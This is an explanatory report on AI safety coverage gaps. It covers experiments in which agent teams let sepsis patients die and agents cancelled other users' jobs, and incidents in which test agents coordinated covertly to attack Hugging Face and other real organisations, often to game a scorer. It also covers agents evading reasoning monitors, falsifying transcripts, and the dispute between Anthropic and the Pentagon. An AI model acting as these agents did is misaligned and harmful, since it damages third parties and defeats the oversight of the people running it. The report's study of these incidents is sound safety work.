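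The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 ((27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100). The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and they had been told that a missed case would be fatal.

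Teams of agents sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted the results on either task from single-agent tests, or the results on the second task from those on the first.

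Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Keeping to an assigned task is normally good behaviour, but here no agent's task included the safety of the whole program.

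The researchers then compared the ordinary team with several other ways of organising the work. The last two columns of the table show how much of each improvement remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Improvement left after accounting for the three behaviours | Share explained |
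|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification seems instead to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Using both was the most reliable fix. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

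The explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap. The researchers assigned the team structures, but they did not control which teams tested their programs, so another difference between the teams could explain part of the result. They also used an AI model to label the agents' behaviour and told it how each program had performed. That could have biased the labels, although the model had to support each one with a quotation from the record. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

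The same model made a very different choice when its work was divided, without being asked to. The single agent is not a perfect standard, though, because it caught more sepsis cases by spending more money, and a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance.

In a third experiment, on writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but most other models showed smaller gaps. An independent ethics lead again improved the Opus 4.1 teams' work. Because every model came from Anthropic, the study cannot show whether teams of other developers' models behave the same way.

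### Agents that work for different people

Agents that aren't on the same team may also interact, for instance when two researchers each ask an agent to run jobs on the same computers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements: giving each user a separate agent, and having a single coordinator serve everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared budget for computing, a queue of software changes waiting for release, a clinic's appointment book, and group orders and bookings. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

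Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings, with agents that could message each other. Each figure is a percentage of the best achievable result.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
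| Software release queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as to eat early because of medication. The coordinator honored such requests about twice as often as separate agents did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as groups grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents sometimes failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived in pieces. In 80% of these cases, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so lack of information was often not the problem.

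For every model but one, clinic agents that could not message each other did at least as well as those that could, probably because they could still share information through patients' notes. For some models, the gap between separate agents and the coordinator almost disappeared when each patient gave all the facts in one call. With GPT-5.6-terra, separate agents then succeeded 89.6% of the time and the coordinator 89.9%.

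No single remedy worked everywhere. A team lead improved the use of the computing budget, much as a safety lead had helped in the sepsis experiment. But when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and let only a lead check out, Opus 5 did little better than on an ordinary rerun, at 47% against 46%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. At the clinic, clearer instructions took Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator apparently did not get the new instructions, so the comparison favours the separate agents, but it does show that using many agents does not necessarily produce a worse result.

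Most of these scenarios measured poor service rather than danger. Nine of the 25 group orders and bookings involved safety, and urgent appointments matter to patients, but none of the failures resembles a mass-casualty attack. The study supports the claim that single-agent tests miss problems between agents more strongly than the claim that those problems would be catastrophic.

### From a measured effect to a share of the risk

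The experiments show that a safety result may not carry over when someone retrains a model, removes its safeguards or has it work with other agents. The effect ranged from almost nothing to almost total failure, so no single multiplier can convert a covered model's test score into the risk from an altered one. Measuring that risk requires testing the model under the altered condition.

The share of harm that falls out of scope depends heavily on how common the altered condition is, which the experiments do not measure. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. If altered and original models received equally dangerous requests, and altered copies handled 5% of them, those copies would produce about 23% of the harmful answers. If they handled half, they would produce about 85%.

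Researchers also tend to study conditions where they expect to find a problem. Srinivasan and colleagues chose their software tasks because earlier work had found a gap between single agents and teams. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% figure for GPT-4o came from eight questions selected after the fact, and that 48 questions chosen in advance gave a rate of 6%. The published effects are real but probably larger than a random sample of altered models would show.

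The experiments measured answers to test questions and decisions in simulations. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict how much practical harm a model could do. A catastrophe would also require someone to use the altered model on a dangerous task, the model to be good enough at it, and every other defence to fail.

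## Incidents during testing, internal use and public use

Experiments can show that a model behaves worse outside its tested conditions, but not how often that leads to real harm. Incident records are more direct evidence of harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations while developers or outside testers were measuring the models' hacking ability. Frameworks and laws only partly cover such testing. They cover public use best. Public use has also produced serious incidents, but most of those involved people who set out to do harm.

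### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during ExploitGym, an internal test of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

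The problem began two months earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the store became an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.

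On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity disabled the store. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but the leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

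The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

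Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and many soon worked out the answers. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

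The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. One stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent sent it "GO". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Tests of single agents would have missed that danger, as they did in the sepsis experiment.

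Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, before OpenAI noticed it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its research systems, and it connected that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July.

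### What the framework excluded and what monitoring missed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some internal agents, but it is unclear whether this one was significant enough to qualify. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a few employees used it. The framework requires OpenAI to guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and a test may not count as such use. However, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group under the framework, which suggests that it considered the incident at least partly in scope.

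Monitoring had a clearer gap. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its monitors centred on internal deployments and major training runs and were "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools" (inference means running a trained model). Eight days later, it specified that monitors reading the models' reasoning covered many of the main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run on the tests in which the incident occurred.

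OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The tools in place at the time raised an alarm on 27 June, but the test continued. A framework with a broader scope would not have changed that decision unless it also specified when staff must stop a test.

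The missing safeguards appear to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In that test, adding the software and standing instructions that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This is some of the best evidence from the incidents that a model can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another, though it comes from a reconstruction, not the original runs.

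OpenAI extended its monitoring, shut down the research model and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It is rewarding models during training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

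The incident was only one reason for these changes. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The company had also found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required a slowdown, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standards. A threshold in the framework led to precautions on Astra before any known harm, whereas the strongest precautions on the research model came after an attack.

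The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was already on high alert when it assessed Astra. OpenAI also said that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but this statement is narrow. Its technical report describes how a different model from the same family, with different later training, regained administrator access during the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### Limits of the outside investigation

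AI executives soon pressed OpenAI for more detail about the incident, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, Fortune reported in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood to investigate.

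OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of those events, though the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

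The agreed questions concerned how the agents behaved. They did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR had previously published a list of what such an investigation could examine, and three topics on it were missing here:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
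- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances; and
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it.

The first omission matters most for judging excluded areas, because one well-documented attack cannot show how common such attacks are.

The investigators also had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, even though some of the attacking agents ran on that model. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

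OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had been aware they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

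These limits do little to weaken the main finding. The investigators estimate that their data contained over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, so they are unlikely to be badly wrong about the scale of the attack. Their account is good but covers only that week, so it should not reassure anyone about the rest of OpenAI's testing.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

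OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth in September:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Its reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
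- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.
- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

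Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because Irregular, the outside company that built all four tests, had connected the environment to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

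In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The open internet connection made the harm possible, but after a fuller study, Anthropic revised its view. In September, it attributed the incidents partly to the models' reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the original record, making it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

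It is also unclear whether Anthropic's framework covered these tests. Its Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models and certain internal ones, and a model that a contractor is testing before release may be neither. The current policy, which took effect after the January incident, has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The closest match is the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

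Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had spent months strengthening its security and its monitoring of internal agents, but that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

Monitoring more tests would have helped, but only with some monitors. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the first three incidents. But one of its newer systems, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Extending that system to every test would therefore not have caught the incident that worried the company most.

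Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that can block an escape attempt and end the task. It also asked outside testers to verify that each environment is sealed, check that every task has a solution, state which targets are allowed and watch the tests live. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

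Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, on broader terms than OpenAI's. METR can read records from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

Irregular's environment also caused an incident involving an OpenAI model. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the model had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. A single mistake by a contractor can therefore affect several developers at once, even those with strict internal controls.

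### A government test and ordinary websites

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AISI took a more deliberate risk by giving agents live internet access, so that they could work more like human attackers, and switching off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), lists 19 such actions in 122 runs of two challenges. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

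Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes two of the actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and reports that AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the third day after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

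Company frameworks applied to the models in this test but provided little control over the setting, because a government body was running the models with reduced safeguards. California's law also adds little control, because giving a third party access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

In September, Anthropic judged that the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The following month, it disclosed milder problems on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some occurred in internal use as well as in tests. Claude had submitted forms it should not have, worked around restrictions to get public data, and exploited basic software flaws to run commands.

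Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company considered these actions less severe than the earlier incidents, but they show that a model can affect outsiders without breaking into anything.

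### A covered danger without its safeguards

A framework can cover a model and a danger and still fail if the company does not apply its safeguards everywhere. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them to help train them.

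About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the users, often without checks that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so the company lacked the records it normally uses to look for misuse.

This incident is a counterexample to the idea that the worst dangers are the ones drafters leave out. Biological weapons are near the top of Anthropic's list of dangers, and the company had already built filters to guard against them. A broader scope would not have helped, but a routine check that the filters were running might have found the fault months earlier.

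### Attacks that used public models

The best-known incident from public use happened before any of these. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

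The attackers used a released model that the company's safeguards and monitoring covered, though monitoring detected the operation only after it was under way. The model and the setting were in scope, but Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so this kind of harm was mainly left to the usage policy. The case is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that the worst risks lie in internal use and testing, but a weaker one to the claim that they lie in harms the frameworks don't cover.

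Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted misuse that included hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and attempted biological misuse. In each case someone was trying to use the model maliciously, whereas nobody in the test incidents intended to harm a real organisation. Extending safeguards to tests would do little to stop a hostile government from misusing a public product, and stricter vetting of customers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

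| Incident and activity | Who was affected | Covered on paper? | Did monitoring run? | Known harm | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal hacking test, July 2026 | Hugging Face, accounts on other services, OpenAI itself | Partly; duties for tests were unclear | Security alerts did; reasoning monitors did not | Private code and limited data taken | Monitoring of all tests with tools for models at or above Sol's level |
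| OpenAI model in Irregular's test, disclosed August 2026 | One website | Partly; the framework covers the developer's models | Did not prevent it | Limited to the site's own data | Review of outside testing |
| Anthropic's four incidents in Irregular's tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | Several companies and 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Unclear for models under test | Mostly sampled reviews afterwards | Data and login details taken | Live blocking and rules for outside testers |
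| AISI's test, July 2026 | Real people and organisations | Models yes, setting mostly no | Yes, but it took about three days to detect the activity | None known | AISI stopped the related tests |
| Claude on real websites, disclosed October 2026 | Government agencies and others | Varied between tests and internal use | Did not prevent it | Anthropic judged it less severe | No live web access in internal evaluations |
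| Contractors' conversations with Claude, 2025–26 | Nobody known | Yes | No; filters and logging were off | None known | Filters had been off until April 2026 |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | About 30 targets | Model yes, but no cyber threshold | Yes | A small number of intrusions | Stronger detection of such misuse |

Most known cases in which a model harmed outsiders without anyone intending it came from testing or internal use. This fits the suspicion that areas weakly covered by frameworks, evaluations and laws are more dangerous, at least for misaligned behaviour. The espionage campaign suggests that deliberate misuse does not follow this pattern, because capable attackers were willing to use a public model despite its safeguards.

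### What the incident record cannot measure

Companies choose most of what the public learns about their tests. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe as the four. A company that never searched this way could report no incidents and appear safer. Silence from victims is also weak reassurance, because organisations have failed to notice Claude's intrusions.

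People running hacking tests also create danger deliberately by removing safeguards, telling a model to break into something and rewarding persistence. A high rate of attacks in these conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Rates would be more useful than a list of incidents, but the available figures are not comparable. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, so up to 16% of attempts involved one. Anthropic counted intrusions into real systems, while AISI deliberately connected the agents to the live internet and counted any unsanctioned action there. Comparing covered and excluded settings would also require a matching count of uneventful runs in public use, which neither organisation published.

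No recorded incident came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a better test score, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. The incidents are good evidence that weakly monitored agents can get into real systems, but a catastrophe would require a far more dangerous goal or target, and no recorded incident involved either.

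## Military and national security use

Outsiders know much less about AI failures in military and intelligence work than about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the customer runs the systems and can classify the results. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) has made a little of this work public. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, according to news reports cited in the lawsuit. The public doesn't know which tasks the models perform, how often they make mistakes, or whether a mistake has killed anyone.

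### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most of the details here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon eventually allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself.

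In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

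A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which the spokesperson called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the Maryland radio station WFMD reported. If so, the bans would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, and the disagreement was about who decides which uses are allowed. Requiring uses to be lawful would not necessarily rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. US policy permits such weapons after review, and Anthropic was concerned that some mass surveillance may be legal. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and have a model turn them into profiles of millions of Americans.

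On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws.

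In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later backed away from that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two rulings under two laws

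Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

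On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate how a product works. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

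The appeals court majority worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, however, the one refusal problem that the government repeatedly cited was at a civilian health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in an operation that one of its executives had reportedly questioned.

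The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts and subcontracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, which covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

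### How far a company can limit government use

A company can decline a contract, but it has little control over a model it has already supplied. Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software could not block anything. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring its own service, but it had no such way to discover a breach of its bans.

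Training a model to refuse a task gives a company more control, because the model will tend to refuse it wherever it runs. A civilian safety framework would count such refusals as a safeguard, but under the appeals ruling they can help justify excluding the supplier.

Exclusion is also expensive for the developer. In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon can buy from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the talks collapsed. One company's limit therefore restricts only the use of its own models, unless its rivals set the same limit. An armed force that runs an open-weight model doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

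Contractors could also become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Future disputes may then be harder to see, which would be a loss because much of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's use of Claude comes from a public disagreement.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Military AI is exempt from most civilian AI law, but other rules apply to it. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not ban these weapons or specify what level of judgement is appropriate.

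Under the directive's testing requirements, a weapon must work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow people to stop it, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate it, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". The Pentagon must by law then notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length (AGORA), but the weapon may already be in use by then.

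It is unclear how much difference the senior review has made. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or officials had waived the review for any that did.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. It therefore does not cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's network, and probably does not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence for an officer choosing targets. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed both cyber operations and intelligence analysis, so these may be more typical uses of a general-purpose model than controlling a weapon.

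Some of these requirements may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or human judgement.

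The laws of war apply whatever the directive requires. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who deliberately breaks these rules can be prosecuted. But the laws don't set an acceptable error rate for a model that recommends targets.

### Comparison with civilian frameworks

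| | Civilian frameworks and laws | US military rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Companies publish capability thresholds, mostly without failure rates | A general safety standard defines acceptable risk; Directive 3000.09 sets approval steps but no failure rate |
| Outside testing | Groups such as METR and AISI test some models, mostly by agreement with the developer | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use |
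| Incident reporting | Some state laws require reports to officials; companies disclose other incidents by choice | Congress must be told about waivers of the weapons review; this duty does not cover accidents |

The Pentagon's testing of Claude is in one respect more independent than most civilian testing, because the developer neither runs nor supervises it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, testers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and human responses. But the Pentagon is also the customer and has its own reasons to want the model approved, and outsiders cannot check what standard it applies.

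Civilian incident reporting is also limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The bigger difference is that civilian victims can speak publicly, as Hugging Face did, whereas a military user may be legally forbidden to describe a failure.

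### Whether defence use is weakening safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West argued in April 2025 that the military's adoption of general-purpose models is weakening long-established risk thresholds. Safety engineers traditionally start with a level of risk that society accepts, then require evidence that a particular system stays below it in particular conditions. One common scale has four Safety Integrity Levels, with level 1 the lowest. A level 1 system may fail 1–10% of the times it is needed, and a level 4 system 0.001–0.01%. By the arithmetic Srivastava used for rare failures, it would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to show through testing alone that a system met even level 4's upper limit of 0.01%.

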